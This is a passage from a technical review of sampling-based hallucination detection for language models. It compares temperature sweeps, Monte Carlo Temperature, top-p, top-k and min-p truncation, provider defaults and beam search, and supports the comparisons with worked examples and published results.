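Fadeeva and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7 and corrected each result towards the model's own distribution with the importance weight $p(y)^{1-1/T}$. Their experiment therefore tests which temperature to sample at when estimating the disagreement at $T = 1$. They used 500 questions from TriviaQA and CoQA, ten resamples, and two base models (models without instruction training), Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first four columns of results give the PRR of the dissimilarity score.

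| $T$ | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, CoQA | Eccentricity (Gemma, TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.561 | 0.455 | 0.451 | 0.619 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.588 | 0.468 | 0.418 | 0.664 |
| 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.599 | 0.465 | 0.431 | 0.689 |
| 1.2 | 0.733 | 0.610 | 0.435 | 0.391 | 0.679 |
| 1.5 | 0.718 | 0.555 | 0.406 | 0.397 | 0.685 |
| 1.7 | 0.680 | 0.569 | 0.372 | 0.304 | 0.690 |

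With exact weights and unlimited samples, every row would be the same. The rows differ because each uses only ten samples and because the simple weight is only approximate for answers longer than one token. On TriviaQA, the dissimilarity score works best at $T = 1.0$ for Gemma and $T = 1.2$ for Llama. On CoQA, it works best at $T = 0.9$ for Gemma and $T = 0.7$ for Llama. Gaps of one or two hundredths between scores mean little with 500 questions. For example, Llama's score on TriviaQA drops to 0.555 at $T = 1.5$ and then recovers slightly. The decline on CoQA at $T = 1.7$ is much clearer.

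The last column shows eccentricity, a score that places each answer as a point in space according to the answers' similarities to one another, then measures how far the scored answer lies from the average of the resamples. For Gemma on TriviaQA, its performance improves up to $T = 1$ and then stays almost level. For Llama on TriviaQA, it barely changes over the whole temperature range, from 0.514 to 0.521. The effect of temperature can therefore depend on the score, even when the resamples are the same.

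### Why the sweeps disagree

The researchers searched different temperature ranges. Cecere and colleagues stopped at 1.0, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues started at 0.7, so they could not have found an optimum at 0.5. They also measured different things. Semantic entropy works less well when garbled answers form extra clusters, reweighted dissimilarity gives improbable answers less influence at high temperatures, and a trained classifier can use token probabilities when the resamples agree. *HACK*, which compared only $T = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, counted errors with low semantic entropy. This count alone does not determine the AUROC, which also depends on how often correct answers have low entropy.

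The scored answer can have a large effect on AUROC if its temperature changes along with that of the resamples. On the known question from the earlier temperature examples, the right answer has probability 0.9 and two wrong ones have 0.05 each. At a very low temperature, the scored answer is almost always right. At $T = 1$ it is wrong one time in ten, and the dissimilarity score catches these errors easily, since 95% of the resamples disagree with a wrong answer but only 10% disagree with the right one. The detector's AUROC could therefore improve even though the system's answers get worse. Semantic entropy would not benefit in this way because it ignores the scored answer.

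If the scored answer changes with temperature, part of any change in AUROC may reflect a different set of errors. Cecere and colleagues avoided this problem by always drawing the scored answer at $T = 0.1$, and Fadeeva and colleagues by using greedy decoding. Pawar and colleagues do not say whether they judged the same answer at every temperature, so their results may have this problem.

The questions also differ. AmbigQA includes "How many jury members [are] in a criminal trial?", to which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A higher temperature produces more of these valid answers, and the extra disagreement does not indicate error. Most HotpotQA questions produced a single cluster, so there was more to gain from additional variety.

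Models differ in how concentrated their probabilities are. Training a model to follow instructions may concentrate them, so that a higher temperature is needed to bring out the alternatives. This would fit the higher optimal temperature of Falcon-7B-Instruct compared with Falcon-40B on TriviaQA, but Falcon-7B-Instruct is also much smaller, which could also account for the difference.

Some experiments also change the prompt between samples. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions and shuffled the answer options before each of the ten resamples. A model that tends to choose the second option, whatever it contains, will then change its answer even at a temperature near zero. Temperature should matter less here because part of the disagreement comes from the shuffling.

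### Monte Carlo Temperature

Since the best temperature varies so much, Cecere and colleagues propose using several at once. They call the method Monte Carlo Temperature. In their experiments it works as follows:

1. Choose a range of temperatures, here 0.1 to 1.0, and a number of resamples, here five.
2. Space five temperatures evenly over the range: 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0.
3. Draw one resample at each temperature.
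4. Pool the five answers and compute the usual score, as if they had all come from the same temperature.

In the general version, the user draws each temperature at random from a distribution. The experiments used five values drawn without replacement from a list of five, so every question received the same five temperatures in random order. This takes as many generations as resampling five times at a fixed temperature.

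Cecere and colleagues measure the percentage by which a method's AUROC falls below that of the best fixed temperature. They identify that temperature from the test questions themselves, so it could not be known in advance. Over 68 combinations of model, dataset and score, the pooled method fell short by 3.77% on average, compared with 5.34% for a single fixed temperature chosen because it worked best on other models and datasets, and 5.85% for a random temperature. The pooled method beat the single fixed temperature in 63% of the combinations and the random one in 72%.

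Averaging the published results separately for each score gives a more uneven picture:

| Score | Pooled temperatures | Best average fixed value | Random fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, plug-in | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Semantic entropy, probability-weighted | 3.0% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Number of meaning clusters | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Entropy over texts, without clusters | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
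| P(True) | 9.2% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

For P(True), pooling did worse than picking one temperature at random. Unlike the other four scores, P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when a new prompt lists the sampled answers as suggestions and asks whether a proposed answer is true. Without P(True), the average shortfalls are 2.6% for pooling, 4.6% for the fixed temperature that is best on average and 5.7% for a random temperature. Pooling therefore looks more useful for scores that measure disagreement than it does in the average over all five scores.

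Much of the benefit of pooling comes from avoiding a few very poor results. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, where semantic entropy works better at low temperatures, the temperature that had worked best elsewhere reached an AUROC of only 0.654. Pooling reached 0.781, slightly above the best fixed temperature's 0.768. But for Falcon-7B-Instruct on BioASQ, the temperature that had worked best elsewhere was also the best fixed temperature there, and it scored 0.773, compared with 0.739 for pooling.

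### The claim of statistical parity

Cecere and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo Temperature achieves "statistical parity" with the best fixed temperature across all scores, models and datasets, at a 95% confidence level. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures. For P(True) with Falcon-7B-Instruct on BioASQ, the best fixed temperature has an AUROC of 0.617, while Monte Carlo Temperature has 0.442, which is worse than guessing. The gap of 0.175 is about five times the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.6, which a standard approximation puts at about 0.035 either way for 1,000 questions with about half answered correctly.

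Most of the other gaps are small enough to be compatible with chance when taken one at a time. But failing to detect a difference does not establish that two methods are equal. Overlapping confidence intervals are also a weak test here, because both methods score the same questions. Comparing them question by question would remove much of the shared noise and could reveal smaller differences. The pooled method came out below the best fixed temperature in 55 of the 68 combinations, whereas true equality would suggest something closer to half. (The combinations are not independent, because several scores reuse the same resamples.)

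The comparison is also biased against Monte Carlo Temperature, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true performance of the temperature that produced it. Suppose five temperatures all had a true AUROC of 0.7, and each was tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The best of the five results would exceed 0.7 by about 0.02 on average, or nearly 3%. The actual bias is smaller because every temperature is tested on the same questions, but it probably accounts for part of the 3.77% shortfall. A fairer comparison would choose the fixed temperature on one set of questions and test it on another.

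For scores based on disagreement, the results suggest that pooling usually performs nearly as well as a well-tuned temperature and, on average, better than a fixed temperature taken from other tasks.

### What the pooled score estimates

A score pooled over temperatures does not estimate the model's uncertainty at any one of them. With one resample from each of the five, the expected share of a meaning $c$ is the average of its probabilities:

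$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_{T_i}(c)$$

The plug-in estimate then approximates the entropy of this averaged distribution, with some error from having only five draws. On the guessed question from the same examples, the answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at $T = 1$. The average over the five temperatures is 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11, and its entropy is 0.82. This is higher than 0.71, the average of the five separate entropies, because it also includes the variation between temperatures.

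For the known question, the pooled entropy is 0.16. No single temperature gives both this value and the guessed question's 0.82. The guessed question has an entropy of 0.82 at about $T = 0.46$, and the known one reaches 0.16 at about $T = 0.70$. The pooled score thus behaves as if the temperature differed between questions, so it needs its own threshold.

The dissimilarity score is easier to interpret, because its average over pooled resamples is the average of the expected scores at the five temperatures. If the scored answer is the most likely one, that average is 0.31 for the guessed question and 0.03 for the known one, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 at $T = 1$.

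Pooling also makes the resamples all agree more often. At $T = 1$, five resamples all agree 59% of the time on the known question and 3% of the time on the guessed one. With the five pooled temperatures, these figures rise to 85% and 14%. This reduces false alarms on the known question but makes the guessed one look certain more often. The draw at 0.1 contributes least, since it gives the most likely answer more than 99% of the time on both questions. Starting the range at 0.3 or 0.4 might use the five draws better, although Falcon-40B's optimum on SVAMP is a reason not to exclude low temperatures altogether.

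### Choosing a temperature with labelled answers

Anyone with a few hundred labelled answers can run their own temperature sweep. The first step is to generate one scored answer per question, using the settings that real users will get, and label each answer right or wrong. These answers stay fixed while only the temperature of the resamples changes, so the same labels work for every temperature and adding another takes only computing time. A sweep with 200 questions, five temperatures and ten resamples per question at each temperature needs 10,000 resamples.

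A sweep of this size can rule out a bad temperature but cannot reliably find the best one. With 200 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Comparing temperatures on the same questions reduces the noise, and a bootstrap (resampling the questions with replacement many times) shows how often the apparent winner changes. Small differences between nearly tied temperatures are no reason to prefer the top one. A second set of labelled questions can then be used to estimate the chosen temperature's AUROC without the bias that comes from picking the highest score.

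The measure used to choose a temperature should match how the detector will be used. Pawar and colleagues found that the best detector on a dataset could change with the false-alarm rate allowed. The best temperature might also depend on that rate. For example, a bank that can tolerate false alarms on only 3% of correct answers should compare how many hallucinations each temperature catches at that limit.

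AUROC also doesn't measure whether a score works as a probability of error. Testoni and Calixto found that Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy among the models they tested on medical questions, but ranked among the worst on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. They also found that reliability varied between medical specialties and types of question. A temperature tuned on cardiology questions may not suit speech therapy, so the labelled questions used for tuning should resemble those the system will receive.

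### Choosing without labelled answers

Computing an AUROC requires labels, but unlabelled resamples can still reveal clearly unsuitable temperatures. If the answers to nearly every question form a single cluster, the temperature may be too low to bring out alternatives. Raising it for a small batch of questions will show whether any appear. If none do, the model may be giving nearly all its probability to one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

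At the other extreme, someone can read a sample of the answers for garbled text and check whether the clustering still makes sense. Judging whether two answers mean the same thing is usually easier than checking whether either is true. The hand check in *Semantic Uncertainty* exposed the failure at $T = 1.5$ with only 100 decisions.

These checks give rough limits for the temperature, but not the best value between them. Choosing the temperature with the fewest single-cluster cases, for instance, would be a mistake, since on AmbigQA the Stacked classifiers worked best where such cases were most common.

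$T = 1$ is a reasonable default for measuring the model's own distribution, and it did well in Fadeeva and colleagues' TriviaQA experiments. If there is reason to expect the best temperature to be well below 1, as with arithmetic problems, Monte Carlo Temperature offers some protection against a bad choice. The evidence for it covers only short answers from models of up to 40 billion parameters, with five resamples each.

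Setting the threshold is a separate difficulty, because nobody can measure the false-alarm rate without labels. A practical substitute is to decide what share of answers people can review, say the most uncertain 5%, and set the threshold to flag that share. This controls the workload, but the number of flagged answers that are wrong remains unknown.

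## Top-p, top-k, min-p and provider defaults

A temperature above zero changes how likely each token is but never rules one out. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero, so they never appear, however many samples are drawn. This helps a hallucination detector when the removed tokens are nonsense, but harms it when one of them would have led to a different answer.

### Three ways to cut off the tail

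The three common rules differ only in which tokens they keep. The sampler ranks all tokens by probability, keeps a set $A$, deletes the rest and rescales:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{M} \;\text{ for } v \in A, \qquad M = \sum_{u \in A} p(u)$$

Top-k fixes the number of tokens in $A$, and top-p fixes the total probability they must reach. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least $m$ times that of the most probable token. *EMTeC* (2024), a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated text, gives 10 to 50 as popular values of $k$ and notes that top-p often keeps from 1 to 1,000 words.

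Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter was born, and each city is a single token. The model favours Vienna, but the right answer is Linz. Seventy implausible tokens have a probability of 0.001 each. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Next token | No truncation | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Min-p, $m=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Prague | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
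| Brno | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Graz | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Linz | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Implausible tokens | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.22 |

Top-k stops after Brno, which excludes Graz and Linz. Top-p keeps Linz because the probabilities of the first four cities add up to 0.89, just below the target. Min-p excludes Linz because its probability is just below the cut-off of $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$. These results depend on the settings. For example, top-k with $k = 5$ would keep all five cities.

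*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) treats min-p as a fixed floor, such as 5%, instead of a fraction of the top token's probability. A fixed floor could remove every token when the model spreads its probability very thinly, so it is worth checking which version a program uses.

### What a detector gains and loses

When the model has learned the answer, unlike in the painter example, the right answer might have probability 0.93, with the same seventy implausible tokens sharing the other 0.07. If each of those tokens counts as a separate meaning, the entropy without truncation is 0.55, although the model is not really uncertain. Top-p and min-p reduce the entropy to zero, and top-k reduces it to 0.02.

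The gap between the two questions is 1.25 without truncation. Top-p widens it to 1.35 because it removes the noise and keeps all five cities. Min-p narrows it slightly, to 1.22. Top-k narrows it to 1.00 because it also removes real alternatives.

Top-p and min-p do worse when one wrong answer dominates. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.91 and the right one with probability 0.06, ten unrestricted resamples have a 46% chance of including the right answer. Top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1 would leave only the wrong answer, so all the resamples would fall into a single cluster however many the user draws. Top-k with $k = 3$ would keep the right answer.

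There is some evidence that top-p cuts hardest when the model strongly favors one next word, as it does after "Barack Obama went to the White". *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) measured how much several rules changed the predictions of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Top-p truncated these low-entropy predictions heavily compared with two rules that drop tokens below a probability threshold. In a factual answer, a rare alternative at such a point may be the only sign that the model is uncertain.

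The theoretical case for truncation is that it keeps text plausible, but plausible text can be false. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) assumes that a model's probability for any token is at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability in human text. The tokens that people would write then hold at least $e^{-\delta}$ of the model's total probability, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for all the others. Deleting every token with a probability at or below $1 - e^{-\delta}$ therefore removes everything people would never write. It may also remove a rare but correct answer, and it can keep a popular misconception.

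### Which distribution the resamples describe

After truncation, the plug-in estimate measures the entropy of $q$, not of the model's own distribution $p$. If the rule deletes a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the difference at a single step is

$$H(p) - H(q) = H_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\big[H(\text{tail}) - H(q)\big]$$

where $H_2(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$, and $H(\text{tail})$ is the entropy among the deleted tokens. *AdaKP* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, shows that the difference is at most $\varepsilon \ln |V| + H_2(\varepsilon)$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. With 5% deleted and 150,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.8 nats, more than the entropy of a coin toss.

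Truncation never raises the entropy over tokens at a single step, because it moves probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, but it can raise the entropy over meanings. Suppose one meaning has a main wording with probability 0.30 and 42 rare wordings with 0.01 each, while another meaning has a single wording with 0.28. Top-k with $k = 2$ removes the rare wordings and changes the split between the meanings from 72–28 to about 52–48.

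In longer answers the rule applies at every step. If $M_i$ is the probability kept at step $i$, a complete answer has probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_i M_i}$$

when all its tokens survive, and zero otherwise. With top-p at 0.9, each $M_i$ is at least 0.9. A 20-token answer drawn without truncation could therefore have as little as a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance of containing only surviving tokens. In that worst case, 88% of the model's probability lies on texts that the truncated sampler cannot produce. Many of those texts would be rewordings, and a meaning only disappears when the rule blocks all of its wordings.

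Weighting each resample by $\prod_i M_i$ corrects the relative probabilities of the surviving answers but cannot recover answers that truncation excluded. It is easier to start from unrestricted resamples and their token probabilities. A user can then estimate the effect of any truncation rule by discarding the answers it forbids and dividing the weights of the rest by $\prod_i M_i$.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophical paper, objects that a user can force a model to look consistent by setting top-p close to zero. It suggests setting both $T$ and top-p to 1 to avoid distorting the model's own probabilities. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) mentions the alternative of treating the sampling rule as part of the model. On that view, the resamples correctly describe the truncated system, which may be the one users talk to. Neither view settles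 which resamples detect errors best, since a distorted distribution might produce scores that better separate wrong answers from right ones.

### Temperature before or after truncation

Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. The order makes no difference to top-k alone, because temperature does not change the ranking. It does matter for the other two rules, as the painter example shows:

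| Settings | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$, top-k 3 | 3 cities | 3 cities |
| $T = 0.5$, top-p 0.9 | 3 cities | 5 cities |
| $T = 0.5$, min-p 0.1 | 3 cities | 4 cities |
| $T = 2$, top-k 3 | 3 cities | 3 cities |
| $T = 2$, top-p 0.9 | 5 cities, 57 implausible tokens | 5 cities |
| $T = 2$, min-p 0.1 | 5 cities | 4 cities |

At $T = 2$, the implausible tokens together hold more than half the probability, so top-p must include most of them to reach 0.9, and they make up 47% of the resamples. Min-p excludes them. Applying min-p with threshold $m$ after temperature is equivalent to applying it with threshold $m^T$ to the original probabilities, so a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.01 at $T = 2$ and 0.32 at $T = 0.5$.

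*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) uses the low-temperature effect to stop models from switching languages. In its example, an English sentence could continue with "fox", "dog", "cube" or the Chinese word for fox. With top-p at 0.75 and $T = 1$, the Chinese word has a more than 16% chance of being sampled. At $T = 0.5$, it falls outside the kept set and cannot be sampled. In a factual answer, the same mechanism would exclude Graz and Linz from the samples.

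A temperature sweep with top-p fixed at 0.9 therefore changes both how often each answer appears and which answers are possible. This may be another reason published sweeps disagree about the best temperature.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a truncation rule that keeps the same tokens at any temperature. At $T = 10$, Llama 3 8B solved 0% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K with top-p and 74.79% with the new rule. The experiment measured accuracy, not hallucination detection, and its temperature was far higher than a detector would use for resampling. But a similar rule might let a detector sample plausible alternatives more evenly without producing garbled text.

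### Experiments with truncation

Very few experiments have varied these settings for a consistency-based detector. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one. Its detector, EigenScore, measures how widely the model's internal vectors spread across ten resamples, with one vector per resample. The tests used LLaMA and OPT models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, which are now old, normally with $T = 0.5$, top-p at 0.99 and top-k at 5. Temperature had a large effect on AUROC, which dropped sharply above $T = 1$, while top-k had little effect.

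The result for top-k may not carry over to higher temperatures. At $T = 0.5$ the top few tokens hold nearly all the probability, and top-p at 0.99 may already have removed the others. In the painter example, these settings leave four cities, so any $k$ of 4 or more has no effect on the resamples. At $T = 1$ without top-p, the choice between $k = 5$ and $k = 50$ would decide whether implausible tokens can appear.

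Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compared two values of top-p directly. Their detector marks the hallucinated words within an answer. It matches each token with its closest counterpart in every resample and flags tokens whose median similarity is low. The table gives the average overlap with human annotations over ten languages, using five resamples. (Overlap is the text that both marked, as a share of the text that either marked.)

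| $T$ | Top-p 0.90 | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| 0.2 | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 38.8% | 38.9% |

The only visible difference is at $T = 0.1$, and about two thirds of it comes from Swedish, where the comparison uses 24 answers. The detector was also weak. Its best version averaged an overlap of 40.9% on the larger test set, while marking every character as hallucinated scored 37.5%. Comparing top-p values of 0.90 and 0.95 at such low temperatures provides little evidence about whether to truncate at $T = 1$.

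Other studies with similar names address different questions. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine deterministic decoding methods and computed uncertainty scores from token probabilities, not from agreement between resamples. Pawar and colleagues varied a setting they call top-k, but it is the number of alternative tokens their detectors read at each step and does not affect which answers the model produces.

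None of these experiments tests min-p, and its benefits for ordinary text are disputed. The 2024 paper that introduced it reported better quality and diversity than top-k and top-p, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and found no advantage over other samplers. They also found that the original human evaluation had left out data and used statistical tests incorrectly.

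The choice of truncation in current detectors is based mostly on convention and on arguments about noise. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, uses top-p to balance diversity and coherence, but the best balance for writing readable text may not be the best one for revealing when a model is guessing.

### Defaults and fixed settings

A user who never chose a truncation rule may still be using one, because open-weight models often come with a settings file, and the software that runs them may apply the file's values for any settings a request omits. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, came with $T = 0.6$ and top-p at 0.9. Testoni and Calixto used the same pair in their medical experiments because these are commonly suggested settings. For the painter question, these settings leave only Vienna, Prague and Brno, and the entropy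 falls from 1.81 to 0.88. Setting $T = 1$ does not remove the top-p limit, so a user who wants unrestricted samples also has to set top-p to 1 and switch off top-k and min-p.

According to Aboulalaâ, the hosted chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also truncate, using top-p by default. A company's API may have different defaults from its chat product, so resamples drawn through the API may not come from the same distribution as the answer a user saw in the chat.

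Some hosted models fix temperature and top-p, or reject requests that set them. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, launched in September 2024 with both fixed at 1. These rules change between model versions, so developers need to check the current documentation for the exact model they use.

To test whether an interface ignores top-p, a user can ask a question that the model can only guess at, ten times with top-p at 1 and ten times with it at 0.1. At 0.1, the sampler picks the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 0.1, so the answers should be almost identical. If they vary as much as they do at 1, the setting probably has no effect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a more formal test, which detects changes in temperature and top-p from a model's outputs.

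Temperature and top-p fixed at 1 cause little trouble for the resamples, which then come from the model's own distribution, but the answer being scored can no longer be generated at a low temperature. One solution is to sample all the answers in the same way, cluster them, and return one from the largest cluster. If the provider fixes the settings at undisclosed values, the scores may still separate right answers from wrong ones, but the threshold has to be set using answers from that same system, and a new model version may need a new threshold.

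The user can also vary things the provider does not control, by drawing more resamples, rewording the question, or shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, as Testoni and Calixto did. Rewording can bring out alternatives that truncation had blocked, because a different prompt gives different token probabilities. Some of the extra disagreement will reflect the wording, so rewording needs its own threshold too.

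## Beam search and other ways to obtain distinct answers

Random sampling often returns the same text more than once. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and counted those that repeated an earlier draw. About 30% to 50% of answers with two to four tokens were repeats, compared with about 17% of answers with eight tokens or more.

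Repeated answers are useful when a detector has only text, because their frequency is the only evidence of how probable an answer is. Someone running the model can read an answer's probability the first time it appears, so further copies use computing time without adding information. On the known question from the earlier examples, whose three answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, ten random draws contain only 1.8 different answers on average.

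*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes this waste in terms of coverage, the total probability of the different texts collected. Random draws add less and less coverage as duplicates accumulate. For a given number of texts, coverage is highest when they are the most probable ones, which beam search looks for directly.

### How beam search works

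The main setting is the beam width $M$, the number of partial answers that the search keeps at each step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. For each partial answer in the beam, compute the probability of every possible next token.
2. Multiply each of these by the probability of the partial answer so far. (In practice, programs add logarithms.)
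3. Pool all the extended answers, keep the $M$ most probable and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete.

No step is random, so the same question gives the same $M$ answers each time, and all of them are different texts. Suppose the answer is a two-token name, with these invented probabilities:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the full name |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (0.40) | Berg (0.50), Holm (0.30), Lind (0.20) | 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 |
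| Boris (0.32) | Falk (0.75), Lind (0.25) | 0.24, 0.08 |
| Clara (0.28) | Roth (1.00) | 0.28 |

Greedy decoding picks Anna and then Berg, with a total probability of 0.20. Beam search with $M = 2$ keeps Anna and Boris after the first token and returns Boris Falk (0.24) and Anna Berg (0.20). Because it drops Clara at that step, it misses Clara Roth, the most probable name. With $M = 3$, it would find that name. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that beam search finds more probable texts than greedy decoding but does not guarantee the most probable one.

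### Weighting the candidates

A random sample contains probable answers more often than improbable ones, so a plain average gives them the right influence. A beam contains each text once. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore weight each candidate $b_i$ by its share of the beam's total probability and compute the dissimilarity score as

$$\hat U_{\text{beam}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(1 - s(b_i, y_*)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}$$

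where $y_*$ is again the scored answer and $s$ the similarity.

Suppose the scored answer has probability 0.90 on one question, and nine other answers with different meanings have 0.01 each. The remaining 0.01 belongs to answers outside the beam, which also disagree with the scored answer. The exact dissimilarity is 0.10, and the weighted beam score is $0.09/0.99 \approx 0.09$. Equal weights would give 0.90, because nine of the ten candidates disagree with the scored answer. On a second question, the scored answer has probability 0.40 and the nine others share 0.50. The exact dissimilarity is 0.60 and the weighted beam score is 0.56, but equal weights would again give 0.90, so they would not distinguish a question the model can answer from one on which it is guessing.

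Real beams are less extreme, because many candidates are rewordings of one another. Fadeeva and colleagues compared equal weights with probability weights on 500 questions from each of two datasets and found smaller differences than the example suggests. On CoQA, probability weights gave the dissimilarity score a higher PRR than equal weights did, at 0.561 against 0.536 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.502 against 0.470 for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the two weightings gave almost the same results for Gemma, but equal weights did better for Llama, at 0.668 against 0.623.

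A likely reason is that the number of rewordings is itself informative. When the model has learned the answer, most of its ten most likely texts may express that one meaning, so even an unweighted count gives a low score. Probability weights also depend on length, since each extra token lowers the probability of a text. A compromise is to raise every probability below some minimum, such as 0.05, to that minimum before computing the weights. With a minimum of 0.05, this method was at most 0.01 worse than pure probability weights in all four comparisons.

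### Less random error, some bias

A beam score has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. Let $m$ be the total probability of the beams, $d_{\text{in}}$ the average dissimilarity inside the beam, and $d_{\text{out}}$ the average over all other answers. The exact score combines the two:

$$U_D = m\,d_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,d_{\text{out}}$$

The weighted beam score equals $d_{\text{in}}$, so its error is $(1-m)(d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}})$. An average over $M$ random samples is correct on average, with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single dissimilarity. Beam search is therefore more accurate when

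$$(1-m)\,|d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}}| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Nobody can compute $d_{\text{out}}$, because it covers all the answers that the search did not return. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore give a condition that depends only on $m$, which is easy to add up. Beam search is better whenever $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt M)$, or 0.842 for ten beams. They derive this condition by setting the gap between $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ to its maximum of 1 and $\sigma$ to its maximum of 1/2.

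The second of these substitutions is a mistake. A larger $\sigma$ means a larger error for random sampling, so a guarantee that beam search is more accurate has to use the smallest possible $\sigma$. Suppose ten beams hold 85% of the probability and all agree with the scored answer, while everything else disagrees. The beam score is 0 and the exact score is 0.15, so the squared error is 0.0225. The expected squared error for ten random samples is $0.85 \times 0.15/10 \approx 0.0128$. Random sampling is therefore more accurate in this case, even though $m$ is above 0.842.

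A valid condition follows from the fact that the difference between the two groups of answers itself creates variance:

$$\sigma^2 \ge m(1-m)(d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}})^2$$

Substituting this minimum into the comparison cancels the unknown gap and leaves $1 - m < m/M$, which simplifies to $m > M/(M+1)$. For ten beams, the threshold is 0.909.

Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions passed even the lower threshold of 0.842. Among questions with answers of up to three tokens, about 30% to 40% did. But beam search can be more accurate than random sampling without passing either threshold, because the answers it leaves out may resemble the ones it returns. For example, with $m = 0.6$, $d_{\text{in}} = 0.5$ and $d_{\text{out}} = 0.7$, the exact score is 0.58 and the beam score is off by 0.08, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.16 if each similarity is either 0 or 1.

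Detection also depends on how the scores rank the questions. The beam's bias may do little harm to the ranking if it lowers most scores by similar amounts, but random sampling error changes the order. For example, the model might give its top answer a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.99 on another. Ten random samples would all be identical 60% of the time on the first question and 90% of the time on the second, so both questions would often score zero. If all the other answers disagree with the top answer and the beam captures nearly all the probability, the beam scores are about 0.05 and 0.01, which puts the questions in the right order every time.

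### Results on short answers

Fadeeva and colleagues compared ten beams with ten random samples on six datasets: TriviaQA, CoQA, HotpotQA, Web Questions (answered from memory), and the multiple-choice sets CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Most had 1,200 to 2,000 questions, but ARC-Challenge had 447. The scored answer came from greedy decoding, with a limit of 10 or 20 tokens. One trained model graded how well that answer agreed with the reference answer, and another supplied the similarities.

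The table gives the PRR averaged over the six datasets. CoCoA multiplies the dissimilarity score by the negative log-probability of the scored answer. Mean token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distributions, is computed from the scored answer alone.

| Model | Dissimilarity, random samples | Dissimilarity, beams | CoCoA, beams | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.422 |
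| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.476 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 | 0.317 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 | 0.407 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.297 |

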